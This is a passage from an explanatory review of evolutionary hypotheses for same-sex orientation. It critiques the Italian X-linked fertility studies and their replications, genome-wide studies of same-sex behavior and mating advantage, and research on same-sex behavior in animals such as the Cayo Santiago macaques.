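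An increase of 31% is also hard to reconcile with how rarely gay men have gay relatives. A single rare X-linked variant would have to give women who carry it about 41% more children to produce that increase, and it would have to make about 73% of the men who carry it gay to stay rare. Then 37% of gay men's brothers, 27% of their maternal aunts' sons and 18% of their maternal uncles would be gay. In the 2004 study, only 5.6% of these relatives were gay. If the variant made fewer of its male carriers gay, it would become common, and heterosexual men's families would have it too.

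Camperio-Ciani and colleagues recognized much of this problem. They wrote that one X-linked variant could not explain both the rarity of homosexuality and the differences in fertility, and suggested combining X-linked variants with others. This led to the two-locus models described earlier. A model with more loci can fit the data more easily, but chance or bias in the samples could also have exaggerated the increase in fertility.

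The heterosexual men's families suggest that something like this happened. In the largest Italian-led sample, their maternal aunts had an average of 1.54 children, compared with 1.84 for their paternal aunts. Camperio Ciani and Pellizzari argue that the X-linked model predicts this difference, because men whose mothers' families carry the variant are more likely to be gay and therefore missing from the heterosexual group. But only about 3% of men are gay, so leaving them out would lower the average for heterosexual men's maternal aunts by about 0.01 children, far less than the observed difference of 0.30. Paternal aunts were on average several years older, and Italian families were shrinking, which could explain part of the difference, but 0.26 remained after the researchers adjusted for age.

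Heterosexual men's maternal aunts had unusually few children, so comparing gay men's aunts with them probably exaggerates the effect. A fairer comparison may be between the two sides of gay men's own families. After adjustment for age, their maternal aunts had 2.00 children on average and their paternal aunts 1.79. This 12% difference is much closer to what the X-linked model can accommodate, but it is only just statistically significant and so is much weaker evidence.

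### Gay relatives on the mother's side

In the 2004 study, gay men had more gay male relatives on their mother's side (22 of 396 male relatives, or 5.6%) than on their father's (12 of 593, or 2.0%), which X-linkage also predicts. However, the researchers counted brothers as maternal relatives and fathers as paternal ones. Brothers are genetically closer to a man than uncles and cousins are, so they should be gay more often whether or not the relevant genes are on the X chromosome. Fathers should be gay less often because they have had children.

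Camperio Ciani and Pellizzari grouped relatives the same way when they reanalyzed an American study whose original investigators had argued against an excess of gay relatives on the mother's side. They calculated that 5.1% of the male relatives who could share a gay man's X chromosome were gay, compared with 2.6% of the others. Comparing maternal uncles with paternal uncles would be fairer.

Inaccurate reporting is also a problem. The heterosexual men in the 2004 study named no gay relatives among 370 men on their mothers' side, though the rate on their fathers' side would have predicted about five, so the researchers did not compare gay men's reports with heterosexual men's. They also noted that mothers and their families spend more time with children, so any influence from the mother's side could be cultural rather than genetic.

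### Tests by other researchers

Independent studies have mostly not found the Italian pattern. The table shows the main tests that covered relatives beyond the immediate family.

| Place and year | Men attracted to men, and to women | Mother's side | Father's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2005 | 301 and 404 | No increase | More aunts, uncles and cousins |
| Britain, 2008 | 147 and 155 | Maternal aunts had more children, among White men only | No increase among White men |
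| United States, 2010 | 694 and 894 | No increase | Grandmothers had more children |
| Samoa, 2012 | 86 and 86 | Grandmothers had more children, aunts did not | Grandmothers had more children, aunts did not |
| Czechia, 2024 | 459 and 7,312 | No increase | Grandmothers had slightly more children |
| Czechia and Slovakia, 2025 | 698 and 843 | No increase | Grandparents had slightly more children |

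The 2005 British study recruited White men at a clinic for sexually transmitted infections. It counted male and female relatives together, so it could not isolate women's fertility. The 2008 study gives the X-linked model some independent support, but its results for non-White men are unreliable. Camperio Ciani and Pellizzari found that one of its tables implied an average of 13.8 children for heterosexual men's mothers, while another implied 5.2.

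They also reanalyzed the American data, estimating the number of children per aunt from the number of male cousins because the published tables did not give it. By this estimate, gay men's maternal aunts had 1.53 children and their paternal aunts 1.26, while heterosexual men's maternal and paternal aunts did not differ significantly. This gives the model some support, because the original team had not set out to support it. But the result depends on an indirect calculation by researchers who favored the model, and Camperio Ciani now says it is not an independent replication.

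*Offspring Production among the Extended Relatives of Samoan Men and Fa'afafine* (VanderLaan, Forrester and colleagues, 2012) compared the relatives of 86 fa'afafine with those of 86 men attracted to women. The researchers chose Samoa because its families are large. A difference in fertility may never show where most couples stop after two children, or once they have a boy and a girl. Maternal grandmothers of fa'afafine averaged 7.29 children, compared with 5.47 for the other men's maternal grandmothers, and paternal grandmothers averaged 6.35 compared with 4.99.

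An X-linked variant cannot explain the increase on the father's side, and it should have affected maternal aunts more than maternal grandmothers. Maternal aunts had an average of 5.28 children, compared with 4.92 in the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 65 and 76 men in the two groups reported on maternal aunts, so the study would probably have missed even a 20% difference. VanderLaan and colleagues considered sexual antagonism still tenable, but a grandmother's children are also a grandfather's, so the counts can't separate her fertility from his. The Samoan birth-order study described earlier found no clear advantage for mothers of fa'afafine.

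A study of the Istmo Zapotec in Mexico found a similar increase in fertility on both sides of the family for feminine muxes, but not for masculine muxes. According to *Fertility of Czech Gay and Straight Men, Women, and Their Relatives*, the increase appeared among the feminine muxes' female relatives on both sides and among their maternal uncles.

The Czech researchers registered their predictions before analyzing the data, so they could not pick a favorable comparison afterwards. They predicted that gay men's mothers and maternal grandmothers would have more children than heterosexual men's. The data supported neither prediction. Gay men's mothers averaged 2.20 children, compared with 2.15 for heterosexual men's mothers, and their maternal grandmothers averaged 2.74, compared with 2.80. The mothers of firstborn gay men did not have more children either. Because small families might hide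 the effect, the researchers also looked separately at Christians, who have larger families. The maternal grandmothers of Christian gay men had significantly fewer children than those of Christian heterosexual men (2.51 compared with 3.11), but the sample included only 55 Christian gay men.

That survey did not ask about cousins, so it could not test whether aunts of gay men had more children. The second survey did ask, using the Czech and Slovak sample discussed earlier for older brothers. The number of children a man's maternal aunts had did not predict whether he was gay (odds ratio 0.99, interval 0.91 to 1.08). If that ratio is for each extra child, the Italian difference between aunts would correspond to a ratio of about 1.36, well above the interval. The 6% difference in the X-linked example would correspond to about 1.08, at the very edge of the interval. The Czech and Slovak data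 therefore contradict the Italian results but do not quite exclude the smaller effect.

The headline of Charles University's *The relatives of gay individuals do not have more offspring* (2025) slightly overstates the second study's result, because gay men's paternal grandparents had somewhat more children. In the first Czech survey, gay men's paternal grandmothers had 5% more children on average (2.95 compared with 2.80). Larger families on the father's side also appeared in the 2005 British study and the American one. This is the most consistent independent finding, and the X-linked model does not predict it.

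The Czech researchers note that variants on other chromosomes could make paternal grandmothers more fertile, but these variants should do the same for maternal grandmothers. Genomic imprinting, in which a gene's effect depends on which parent it came from, could make the two sides differ, but Camperio Ciani has so far seen no consistent pattern among grandparents that points to it. The Czech researchers preferred not to read much into such a small effect.

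Each side can blame the other's negative results on the populations studied. VanderLaan and colleagues think low fertility hides the effect, whereas Camperio Ciani and Pellizzari think it makes the effect easier to see, because food and social conditions then limit family size less than motivation does. Either view is plausible, but if the prediction can fail in both large and small families without counting against the model, it is a weak test. Camperio Ciani now says researchers should use the model to predict beforehand how large the effect should be in a given population.

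### Families of lesbian women

Only one large study has examined the wider families of lesbian women, and it comes from the same Italian program. In 2018 Camperio Ciani's group surveyed 487 lesbian, 163 bisexual and 808 heterosexual women, who reported on 30,203 relatives. Lesbian women aged 45 or over had 0.31 children on average, 80% fewer than the 1.54 for heterosexual women of the same age. This is the same reduction assumed in the examples for men.

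| Relatives | Children, lesbian women's families | Children, heterosexual women's families | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 2.43 | 2.22 | Yes |
| Maternal aunts | 1.79 | 1.84 | No |
| Maternal uncles | 1.81 | 1.55 | Yes |
| Paternal aunts | 1.99 | 1.81 | Yes |
| Paternal uncles | 1.81 | 1.68 | No |
| Maternal grandparents | 3.52 | 3.46 | No |
| Paternal grandparents | 3.47 | 3.42 | No |

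Camperio Ciani considers this pattern compatible with balancing selection, since some relatives on both sides of the family had more children. But the increase is uneven in a way that no simple model predicts. If the variants reduced women's fertility and raised men's, uncles on both sides should have more children and aunts should not. If people with one copy of a variant were more fertile, the increase should be as large for maternal aunts as for paternal aunts. The result for parents is also weak evidence, because it only means that lesbian women had more siblings, and birth order can affect the number of siblings just as it does for gay men.

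In the first Czech survey, lesbian women's parents had fewer children than heterosexual women's parents (2.09 vs. 2.20 for mothers and 1.97 vs. 2.16 for fathers). This does not replicate the earlier finding, but with only 79 lesbian women in the survey, it is weak evidence against it.

The Czech researchers suggest that female homosexuality may not have reduced fertility much among our ancestors, in which case no compensating benefit would be needed. In their survey, lesbian women had 1.21 children and heterosexual women 1.55, a much smaller difference than in Italy. However, only 59% of the lesbian women (47 of 79) answered the question about children, compared with 83% of heterosexual women. If childless women were more likely to skip it, the figure for lesbian women is too high. The idea is still plausible, since women in many past societies had little choice about marriage, but these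 data hardly support it.

### Shared child care and co-wives

Two other hypotheses about women concern sexual fluidity, which is the capacity for attractions to change with circumstances, relationships or time. They propose benefits for women who can be attracted to other women and still have children with men. They do not explain a stable lesbian orientation that greatly reduces how many children a woman has.

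Barry Kuhle and Sally Radtke proposed in 2013 that sexual fluidity helped mothers whose children's fathers had died, left or contributed little. Such a mother could bond with another woman, who would help to raise the children. To confirm this, researchers would have to show that more fluid women receive more help with child care when fathers are absent, and that more of their children survive as a result. So far the evidence is only indirect.

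Satoshi Kanazawa suggested in 2017 that sexual fluidity reduced conflict between women married to the same man. In a large American survey that followed young people into adulthood, more fluid women had more children, while more fluid men did not. But women who married or became parents early also tended to become more fluid later, which is a problem for the hypothesis because a change in attraction cannot have caused earlier births. The survey also didn't measure whether sexual relationships between co-wives reduce conflict and help their children, which is the hypothesis's main claim.

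A 2025 study by Camperio Ciani and Daiana Colledani gives another reason to treat fluidity and lesbian orientation separately. Using online tests of automatic associations and direct questions, they found that some attraction to women was widespread among the women they tested, often alongside attraction to men. This attraction was only weakly related to whether the women identified as non-heterosexual, and was not associated with how many children they had. The participants chose to take part, so the study can't show how common such attraction is among women generally. But if it is common and doesn't affect fertility, no compensating benefit is needed to explain why it persists.

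### What would decide the question

In the October 2026 reassessment, Camperio Ciani keeps the X-linked model only as one falsifiable possibility within a broader account, in which variants of many genes may persist because they benefit other carriers. This is a considerable and reasonable retreat from the 2008 conclusion that sexual antagonism was firmly established, but it may still overrate the X-linked model. Nearly all the positive evidence comes from one research program, the largest differences it reported exceed what a simple version of the model allows, and the best independent test found no effect among maternal aunts.

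Camperio Ciani describes the study that would settle the matter. A different team of researchers would have to count the children of mothers and of maternal and paternal aunts and grandmothers in the same families. They would adjust for older brothers, total siblings, year of birth, the general level of fertility, resemblance within families, and how they found the participants. The study would need roughly 2,000 maternal aunts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6% difference. A population register that reached back to grandparents could supply that many without relying on anyone's memory.

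The Czech researchers suggest focusing on gay men who have at least one gay male relative. These men are more likely to carry the relevant variants, so any effect on their female relatives should be larger and easier to find.

If only the maternal relatives had more children, this would be the first strong independent support for the X-linked model. If relatives on both sides had more, this would point to variants on other chromosomes. If neither side had more, such a large sample would rule out any sizable effect on women's fertility, but not tiny benefits spread over thousands of variants, which only genome studies could detect.

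## Genome-wide studies of same-sex behavior

Geneticists now have data from hundreds of thousands of people, enough to look for benefits too small to show up in family trees. They have used these data to find variants that make same-sex behavior slightly more likely, and to check whether people who carry those variants but have never had a same-sex partner have more partners or children than others.

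### How geneticists link variants to behavior

People's genomes commonly differ by a single DNA letter at millions of positions. In a genome-wide association study, researchers test at each of these positions whether people with one letter report a trait more often than people with another. At one position on chromosome 11, Ganna and colleagues found that 4.0% of men with one G and one T had had a male partner, compared with 3.6% of men with two Ts.

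Distinguishing such a small difference from chance requires a very large sample. A genome-wide study makes the equivalent of about a million separate tests, so the usual 5% threshold would produce about 50,000 false positives. Geneticists therefore accept only results that chance would produce less than once in 20 million tests. To have a 50% chance of detecting a difference between 4.0% and 3.6%, they need about 136,000 men of each type.

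A variant that passes this test may not be the cause. People inherit neighboring stretches of DNA together, so a variant's measured effect includes the effects of everything linked to it (Borsa, Miyagi and colleagues, 2024, *The New Genetics of Sexuality*). The test also can't show whether the variant influences attraction, personality or willingness to answer the question.

A genetic correlation measures how far the same variants influence two traits in the same direction. Suppose that only four variants matter:

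| Variant | Effect on trait A | Effect on trait B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 |
| 4 | −2 | −2 |

Multiplying the two effects of each variant and adding the results gives 4 − 1 − 1 + 4 = 6. If the effects had matched exactly, the total would have been 10, so the genetic correlation is 6/10, or 0.6. A value of 1 means the variants affect both traits in the same proportions, 0 means their effects are unrelated, and −1 means their effects are exactly opposite. Real calculations use hundreds of thousands of variants and correct for chance errors in their estimated effects.

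Researchers can estimate which genetic variants are associated with having had a same-sex partner, then see what effects those variants have in people who have never had one. This lets them look for a hidden benefit in heterosexual carriers.

### Many variants with tiny effects

Ganna and colleagues combined data from 408,995 participants in the UK Biobank and 68,527 customers of the genetic-testing company 23andMe. Of these people, 26,827 had had at least one same-sex partner. Five positions in the genome passed the threshold for statistical significance: two in men and women together, two in men only and one in women only. Three of the five also showed an association in smaller studies, totaling about 15,000 people, that mostly measured identity or attraction.

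One of the two positions found in men lies among genes for smell receptors. The other is near a gene involved in sexual development, and the variant there is also associated with male baldness, which depends partly on sex hormones. These findings suggest a possible mechanism, but nobody has established how either variant would affect attraction.

Together, the common variants the researchers measured accounted for 8 to 25% of the variation in same-sex behavior, depending on the method and on how common they assumed the behavior to be. Comparing relatives within the UK Biobank gave an estimate of 32% for the total genetic contribution, with an interval from 11 to 54%. Common variants may therefore account for a quarter to three quarters of the heritability. Rare variants could account for much of the rest, so these figures do not rule out a balance between mutation and selection, the explanation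 that Keller and Miller favored for psychiatric disorders.

Ganna and colleagues found that each chromosome contributed roughly in proportion to its size. There was no excess of associations on the X chromosome, and no single variant there passed the threshold. A small 1993 study led by Dean Hamer had reported a link between the X chromosome and male orientation. The X-linked variant in the earlier example, which 12% of men carried and which made a fifth of those carriers gay, would have stood out far more clearly than any of the five variants the researchers found. X-linked variants with small effects remain possible, but these data give no reason to single out the X chromosome.

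The genetic correlation between same-sex behavior in men and in women was 0.63, whereas for most traits studied, the correlation between the sexes is close to 1. Some of the variants that matter in men therefore matter less in women, or not at all. This is another reason to think the sexes may need different explanations.

These findings cannot be used to predict an individual's behavior. Polygenic scores, which add up a person's variants weighted by their estimated effects, explained less than 1% of the variation in identity or attraction in other samples. The Molecular Ecologist's *What do we know about the genetics of “born this way?”* (2024) illustrates how little one variant reveals. If 4% of men have same-sex experience and a variant raises that share by a tenth, only 44 of every 1,000 carriers have such experience. A developer nevertheless used the results to build an app called "How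 Gay Are You?", which was removed after geneticists protested.

Borsa and colleagues consider the findings extremely minimal, even for genetics. They write that each replicated variant explained about 1% of the variation, but that figure is far too high. The difference between 4.0% and 3.6% corresponds to at most about a tenth of a percent. Weak prediction matters much less for evolution than for an app, because selection acts on the average over all of a variant's carriers. An effect too small to predict one man's behavior can still change the variant's frequency over thousands of years.

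### No single scale from heterosexual to gay

Researchers often place people on a scale with exclusive attraction to the other sex at one end and exclusive attraction to their own sex at the other. If one set of genetic influences moved people along that scale, the variants that distinguish people who have had same-sex partners from people who haven't should also distinguish people who have had only same-sex partners from people who have had partners of both sexes.

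Ganna and colleagues looked for variants associated with the proportion of same-sex partners among people who had had at least one. The genetic correlation between this proportion and ever having had a same-sex partner was 0.03 in men and −0.31 in women, so the variants involved were largely different. They also compared heterosexual people separately with several groups that differed in their proportion of same-sex partners. The genetic correlation between having less than a third same-sex partners and having exclusively same-sex partners was only 0.13. The correlation between having more than two thirds same-sex partners and having exclusively same-sex partners was 0.95.

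A benefit linked to occasional same-sex behavior may therefore do little to explain exclusive same-sex orientation, which lowers fertility much more. In the UK Biobank data, people with any same-sex partners had fewer children on average than others, and the difference was larger for those with a higher proportion of same-sex partners.

### More partners for heterosexual carriers

Zietsch and colleagues (2008) first tested the idea of a mating advantage with data on twins. Psychologically feminine men and masculine women were more likely to be non-heterosexual, but those who were heterosexual had more opposite-sex partners than other heterosexuals. Shared genetic influences partly explained both patterns. Heterosexuals with a non-heterosexual twin also had more partners than heterosexuals whose twin was heterosexual, though this was only a trend.

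In 2021, Zietsch and colleagues repeated the test with genomic data. They estimated how genetic variants were associated with number of partners among 358,426 people who had only had opposite-sex partners, then compared these associations with those for same-sex behavior. The two were positively correlated. Heterosexual people who carried more of the variants linked to same-sex behavior tended to have had more opposite-sex partners.

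In the University of Queensland's *Why has same-sex sexual behaviour persisted during evolution?*, Zietsch reports that the result held in an independent sample. It also remained largely the same when the researchers counted only people whose partners were mostly or exclusively of their own sex, although the smaller sample made it less certain. Variants linked to risk-taking, openness to experience and physical attractiveness explained part of the correlation, but most of it remained unexplained.

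The researchers also simulated a population over many generations. Each individual had a small genome that affected both its tendency to have same-sex partners and the number of opposite-sex partners it could reproduce with. When the same variants increased both, same-sex behavior persisted even though it lowered reproduction. Without a compensating benefit, it would probably have disappeared.

A simple calculation shows how a balance could arise. Suppose the variants linked to same-sex orientation become more common in equal steps. In the liability threshold model described earlier, these steps might raise the share of gay people from 2.4% to 3.0%, then to 3.8% and then to 4.6%. Each step adds more gay people than the last because more people are already close to the threshold. If gay people have 80% fewer children, the three steps lower average fertility by about 0.5%, 0.6% and 0.7%. Suppose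 each step also raises average fertility by 0.55% because heterosexual carriers have extra children. Selection then favors the variants while fewer than about 3% of people are gay and opposes them above that level.

This kind of balance keeps the trait's prevalence steady but, like most of the trade-offs described earlier, does not preserve any particular genetic variant. Heritable differences in orientation would therefore still depend partly on new mutations.

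### Children before and after the pill

Having more partners matters to evolution only if it leads to more children. Scimex's *How did homosexuality evolve?* reports that Zietsch and colleagues treated the number of partners as a sign of mating success, reasoning that it would have led to more children in the past. This reasoning is stronger for men than for women, because pregnancy and nursing limit how many children a woman can have, however many partners she has.

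Siliang Song and Jianzhi Zhang, biologists at the University of Michigan, suspected that contraception had ended the link between having more sexual partners and having more children. The University of Michigan's *Contraception, evolution and the genetic maintenance of same-sex sexual behavior* (2023) describes their 2023 study of more than 300,000 UK Biobank participants. Heterosexual people with more partners had more children before the 1960s, but fewer since then.

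They then divided the participants by the year in which they first had sex. The variants linked to same-sex behavior correlated with having more children among those who started between 1950 and 1959, but with having fewer among those who started in the 1960s. The contraceptive pill became available to married British women in 1961 and to unmarried women in 1967, so the timing is consistent with the pill having reversed the correlation.

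The evidence for the earlier period is weaker than this suggests. The UK Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010, so nobody in the 1950s group was older than about 23 when they first had sex. People who first have sex early may differ genetically from others of their generation, for example in their willingness to take risks. Many in this group also had their children in the 1960s, when the pill was already available. Later marriage, legal abortion and longer education changed family life in the same period, and timing alone cannot separate their effects from those of contraception.

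Song and Zhang expect the variants to become rarer unless some new benefit arises. The decline would be extremely slow. At the 0.15% disadvantage used in earlier examples, a variant carried on 20% of chromosomes would fall to about 19.95% in two generations. Yet the share of UK Biobank participants who report a same-sex partner has risen steadily with year of birth, probably because of growing social acceptance. A trait can become more common, or at least more commonly reported, even as selection acts against the variants associated with it.

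### Bisexual men and risk-taking

Song and Zhang (2024) concluded that the old mating advantage no longer operates, so they looked for another benefit and analyzed bisexual and exclusive same-sex behavior separately. Variants linked to bisexual behavior in men were associated with having more children, while those linked to exclusive same-sex behavior were associated with having fewer.

Men with a history of bisexual behavior have fewer children than heterosexual men, according to The Advocate. The benefit again appears in other carriers. The University of Michigan's *Genetic variants underlying male bisexual behavior, risk-taking linked to more children* reports that heterosexual men with the variants father more children than average. A correlation between the variants and number of children across all men covers both groups, so it is closer to what selection acts on than a count of partners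 is.

Song and Zhang attribute the extra children to risk-taking. Men who described themselves as risk-takers tended to have more children and to carry more of the variants linked to bisexual behavior. When they removed the genetic influences shared with risk-taking, the correlation between bisexual behavior and the number of children disappeared. On their account, selection favors the variants because they make men more willing to take risks, and bisexual behavior is a by-product.

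The study measured risk-taking with one question that did not mention any particular kind of risk. Zhang thinks the answers probably reflect unprotected sex and promiscuity, among other things. That is plausible, but anything closely associated with risk-taking, such as leaving school early and starting a family young, could produce the same result. The Advocate also reports concern that the study would encourage stereotypes about bisexual people. Zhang replied that he and Song made no moral judgment about risk-taking, which has advantages and disadvantages.

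The 2024 result is compatible with the earlier finding that the variants are now associated with having fewer children overall, because the earlier analysis combined men with women and bisexual with exclusive same-sex behavior. But it means the positive correlation in the 1950s group could come mainly from variants linked to bisexual behavior. If so, there is no direct evidence that variants linked to exclusive same-sex attraction ever increased the number of children people had.

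### Could the measurements create the benefit?

Whether someone has ever had a same-sex partner depends on opportunity as well as desire, as Diamond stresses. This could explain why heterosexuals who carry variants linked to same-sex behavior have more partners, without any hidden advantage. If a variant only made people seek more partners, and each new partner had a 0.5% chance of being of the same sex, someone with 5 partners would have a 2.5% chance of having had a same-sex partner, and someone with 20 would have a 9.5% chance. Geneticists would then link the variant to same-sex behavior and also find that heterosexuals who carry it have more partners.

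The stricter definition that Zietsch and colleagues tried is the best answer to this objection, because curiosity and opportunity rarely explain why someone has mostly same-sex partners. It gave a similar result, which is reassuring, but the estimate was less certain, so the effect could be much smaller. Ganna and colleagues also found genetic correlations of at least 0.83 between same-sex behavior and same-sex attraction, identity and fantasies. The behavior measure therefore reflects more than curiosity and opportunity, but these correlations come from the 23andMe sample, whose members chose to answer a survey about sexual orientation.

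In the 23andMe sample, 18.9% had had a same-sex partner. If the true figure among 23andMe customers was 8%, those with same-sex partners were about 2.7 times as likely as others to take the survey. The UK Biobank also consists of volunteers, and *Probing the genomic landscape of human sexuality*, a critical review, puts participation below 6% for the UK Biobank and below 2% for 23andMe. A variant that makes people more open about sex, or more interested in surveys, could therefore be mistaken for one that influences same-sex behavior. However, 23andMe and the UK Biobank recruited people in different ways, and the genetic correlation between their results was still 0.87, so selective participation is unlikely to explain most of the findings.

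The honesty of participants' answers is harder to check. Sex between men was a crime in England and Wales until 1967, and many older participants may have concealed it. If willingness to disclose sexual experience is partly heritable, the variants that increase it would be associated with reporting both a same-sex partner and more opposite-sex partners. Concealment would also place some bisexual people in the group recorded as having only opposite-sex partners. If those people had many partners, they could account for part of the apparent advantage among heterosexuals. Counts of children are much less vulnerable to this problem, so the fertility studies are valuable even though they reflect modern conditions.

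There is some evidence that the variants affect more than whether adults disclose same-sex behavior. Among Swedish adolescents, the polygenic score was associated with attraction at age 15, before most people have had many partners. But the teenagers reported their own attractions, and the score explained very little of the variation.

Geneticists also disagree about what causes the genetic correlations. A variant may affect two traits by separate routes (horizontal pleiotropy), or it may affect one trait that then influences the other (vertical pleiotropy). *Causal Influences of Same-Sex Attraction on Psychological Distress and Risky Sexual Behaviors* cites twin research suggesting that genetic influences on orientation lead to risky sexual behavior through vertical pleiotropy. Vertical pleiotropy cannot easily explain a benefit among people attracted only to the other sex, though it could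 operate in people who feel some same-sex attraction but have never acted on it.

Nearly all these data come from people of European ancestry in a few rich countries, and the researchers excluded people whose recorded sex did not match their chromosomes. Evidence from elsewhere is sparse. *Discovery of new genetic loci for male sexual orientation in Han population* describes a Chinese study of 521 gay men and 1,270 heterosexual men. No variant passed the usual threshold in its first stage, as expected with so few people, but according to The Molecular Ecologist, the 2019 results had some predictive power in the Chinese sample. This is modest evidence that some of the variants matter outside Europe and for orientation as well as behavior.

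More recent work has not settled why the variants persist. In her 2026 review, Diamond still calls the 2019 study the largest and most reliable of its kind. Camperio Ciani treats a benefit to other carriers as possible but not established, as do Felesina and Zietsch, according to Stewart-Williams's summary.

Trade-offs of this general kind are common. In *Extensive antagonistic variants across the human genome*, Bian, Hivert and colleagues identified 219 regions containing variants with conflicting effects on different diseases or traits. These regions cover about 11% of the blocks of DNA that people tend to inherit as a unit. The conflicts do not necessarily involve fertility, so they make a trade-off in same-sex orientation more plausible but do not show that one exists.

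### A benefit to the variant, not to gay people

The Molecular Ecologist argues that variants for same-sex orientation could persist without any compensating benefit if there are enough of them, because selection against each one is then weak. But even weak selection can make a variant rare over enough generations. For example, the variant on chromosome 11 raises the share of men with a male partner from 3.6% to 4.0% and has no detectable effect in women. If the additional men have 30% fewer children, the variant loses about 0.06% of its copies each generation, averaged over both sexes. Its frequency would halve in about 29,000 years and fall to about a thousandth of its original level over the roughly 300,000 years that our species has existed.

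If a variant that old is common, chance, a smaller reduction in fertility in the past, or a benefit to other carriers must therefore have helped keep it common. As in the earlier example, the benefit could be tiny. One extra child for every 400 male carriers who have never had a male partner would make up for the loss.

Selection would then preserve the variant even though it sometimes contributes to an orientation that reduces reproduction. The orientation would be a by-product, like sickle-cell disease. But researchers have measured the benefit of the sickle-cell variant directly and know how it depends on the environment. For same-sex orientation, they have a correlation with number of partners, a correlation with number of children that changed sign within a few decades, and no known biological mechanism.

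Researchers could use ancient DNA to test for a lasting benefit without relying on modern birth rates. If a benefit has long balanced the loss of fertility, the average frequency of the variants linked to exclusive same-sex behavior should have stayed about the same over the past 10,000 years. A steady decline would suggest that selection was removing them. Researchers would need better estimates of which variants matter, and would have to allow for migration and for selection on the variants' other effects.

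## Same-sex behavior in other animals

The explanations so far treat attraction to the other sex as the starting point and same-sex attraction as the thing to explain. Observers have recorded same-sex behavior in more than 1,500 species, from nematode worms to primates, and Monk, Giglio and colleagues (2019), in *An alternative hypothesis for the evolution of same-sex sexual behaviour in animals*, asked why biologists assume that animals originally mated only with the other sex. If that assumption is wrong, same-sex behavior may not be a deviation that needs explaining.

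### Mating without telling the sexes apart

In Scientific American's *Why Is Same-Sex Sexual Behavior So Common in Animals?*, Monk and colleagues argue that the first animals to mate probably did so with any member of their species they met. An animal can recognize the other sex only if the sexes differ in size, color or smell and it can sense the difference, and all this is unlikely to have evolved at the same moment as sexual behavior itself. In their account, some descendants became choosier because same-sex mating greatly reduced their reproduction. In others it had little effect on reproduction, so it persisted and sometimes took on new uses. Monk and colleagues think biologists have overestimated how much same-sex mating reduces reproduction. Animals often mate many times to produce a few offspring, and a mating with the same sex may waste no more than any other mating that fails.

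Some living animals still seem to mate without regard to sex. Certain sea urchins pair up in the spawning season, which probably helps sperm reach eggs. Darwinian Conservatism (2019), a blog, reports 26 pairs, of which 12 were male-female, 7 male-male and 7 female-female. Random pairing would give about 13 male-female pairs. The count rules out a strong preference for the other sex, but it is too small to rule out a mild one.

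Dickins and Rahman (2020), in *Ancestral primacy of same-sex sexual behaviour does not explain its stable prevalence*, did not object to the idea that early animals mated indiscriminately, but argued that ancestry cannot explain how common same-sex behavior is now. The ancestors of whales had legs, but that does not explain why cows still have them and whales don't. Once males and females produced different kinds of sex cells, selection should quickly have favored animals that could find a mate of the other sex, so any same-sex behavior that remains still needs an explanation. It might be a remnant in some animals, an adaptation in others and a developmental error in still others, even within one population. Dickins and Rahman also thought it odd that Monk and colleagues had not discussed heritability, since selection acts only on heritable differences.

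In *Understanding same-sex sexual behaviour requires thorough testing rather than reinvention of theory*, Clive, Flintham and Savolainen (2020) argued that biologists should test existing theories and, in particular, explain how indiscriminate mating could persist over evolutionary time. Lerch and Servedio (2023) summarize the objection this way in *Indiscriminate Mating and the Coevolution of Sex Discrimination and Sexual Signals* and try to answer it with their own models.

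In the simplest version, an animal searches for mates and can either accept whoever it meets or take the trouble to check. Suppose that it has a 10% chance of dying before each breeding attempt. It will then make nine attempts on average, and if it never checks, 4.5 of them will be with the other sex. Now suppose that checking always works but takes time and attracts predators, so the risk of death rises to 20%. The animal makes only four attempts, all with the other sex, and does worse than if it had not checked. If checking raises the risk only to 12%, it makes about 7.3 attempts and does much better. With equal numbers of males and females, never checking is the best strategy when

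c > d(1 − d)s

Here d is the ordinary risk of death, c is the risk that checking adds, and s is the chance that a potential partner's sex is recognizable. When d is 10% and the sexes are easy to tell apart, checking has to add more than 9 percentage points to the risk for indiscriminate mating to be favored. When the sexes look nearly alike and s is only 0.1, adding 0.9 points is enough. Indiscriminate mating therefore makes sense for an urchin on the dark sea floor, but it is a poor explanation for same-sex behavior in monkeys, which can tell males from females at a glance.

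In the 2023 model, the differences between the sexes can also evolve. Signaling one's sex and looking for such signals are useful only together, so if both have drawbacks, neither can evolve in a population that lacks them. Lerch and Servedio conclude that the first recognizable difference between males and females probably arose as a by-product of having separate sexes. This makes indiscriminate mating a plausible starting point, as Monk and colleagues proposed, but does not explain same-sex behavior in species that long ago evolved the ability to tell the sexes apart. Lerch and Servedio add that their model has no bearing on human sexuality, because it leaves out social life and same-sex attraction.

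### The macaques of Cayo Santiago

Clive, Flintham and Savolainen followed their own advice and tested existing theories on rhesus macaques. They studied 236 males from a free-living colony of about 1,700 on Cayo Santiago, a small island off Puerto Rico. The colony descends from 409 monkeys that a researcher brought from India in 1938. Live Science's *Male monkeys on tiny island have way more sex with each other* reports that in three periods, in 2017, 2019 and 2020, observers identified males by their tattoos and logged each time one mounted another male, was mounted by one, or mounted a female. It adds that island staff trap every infant and take DNA to identify its parents, so the researchers had a family tree going back decades.

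Researchers saw 72% of the male macaques mount other males and 46% mount females. Savolainen accepts that this gap may be partly due to males often guarding females from rivals, so it does not show that the males preferred each other. The team saw similar behavior among wild macaques in Thailand, so it is not unique to this population.

Clive, Flintham and Savolainen (2023), in *Same-sex sociosexual behaviour is widespread and heritable in male rhesus macaques*, estimated the behavior's heritability at 6.4%. They estimated its repeatability, the share of the variation that reflects lasting differences between individuals, at 19.35%. About four fifths of the variation therefore came from inconsistency in individual males' behavior, and genes accounted for a third of the rest. For comparison, the working figure for the heritability of human orientation is around 30%. Selection can still act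 on the behavior despite its low heritability. In *Male rhesus macaques often have sex with each other* (2023), the team put its "evolvability", which measures how fast selection could change a trait, at 14.9% per generation.

The family tree also helped researchers test whether same-sex behavior reduces reproduction. If genes that made a male mount other males also made him neglect females, mounting males and mounting females should be negatively correlated genetically. *Causes and consequences of same-sex sociosexual behaviour in male rhesus macaques* (Clive, 2022), a doctoral thesis on the same animals, found no genetic correlation between the two. Males that engaged in more same-sex behavior fathered slightly more offspring, but Scientific American's *Male Monkeys Have More Sex with Other Males Than with Females* notes that the difference was not statistically significant. Live Science's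 report that the behavior "boosted reproduction success" therefore overstates this result.

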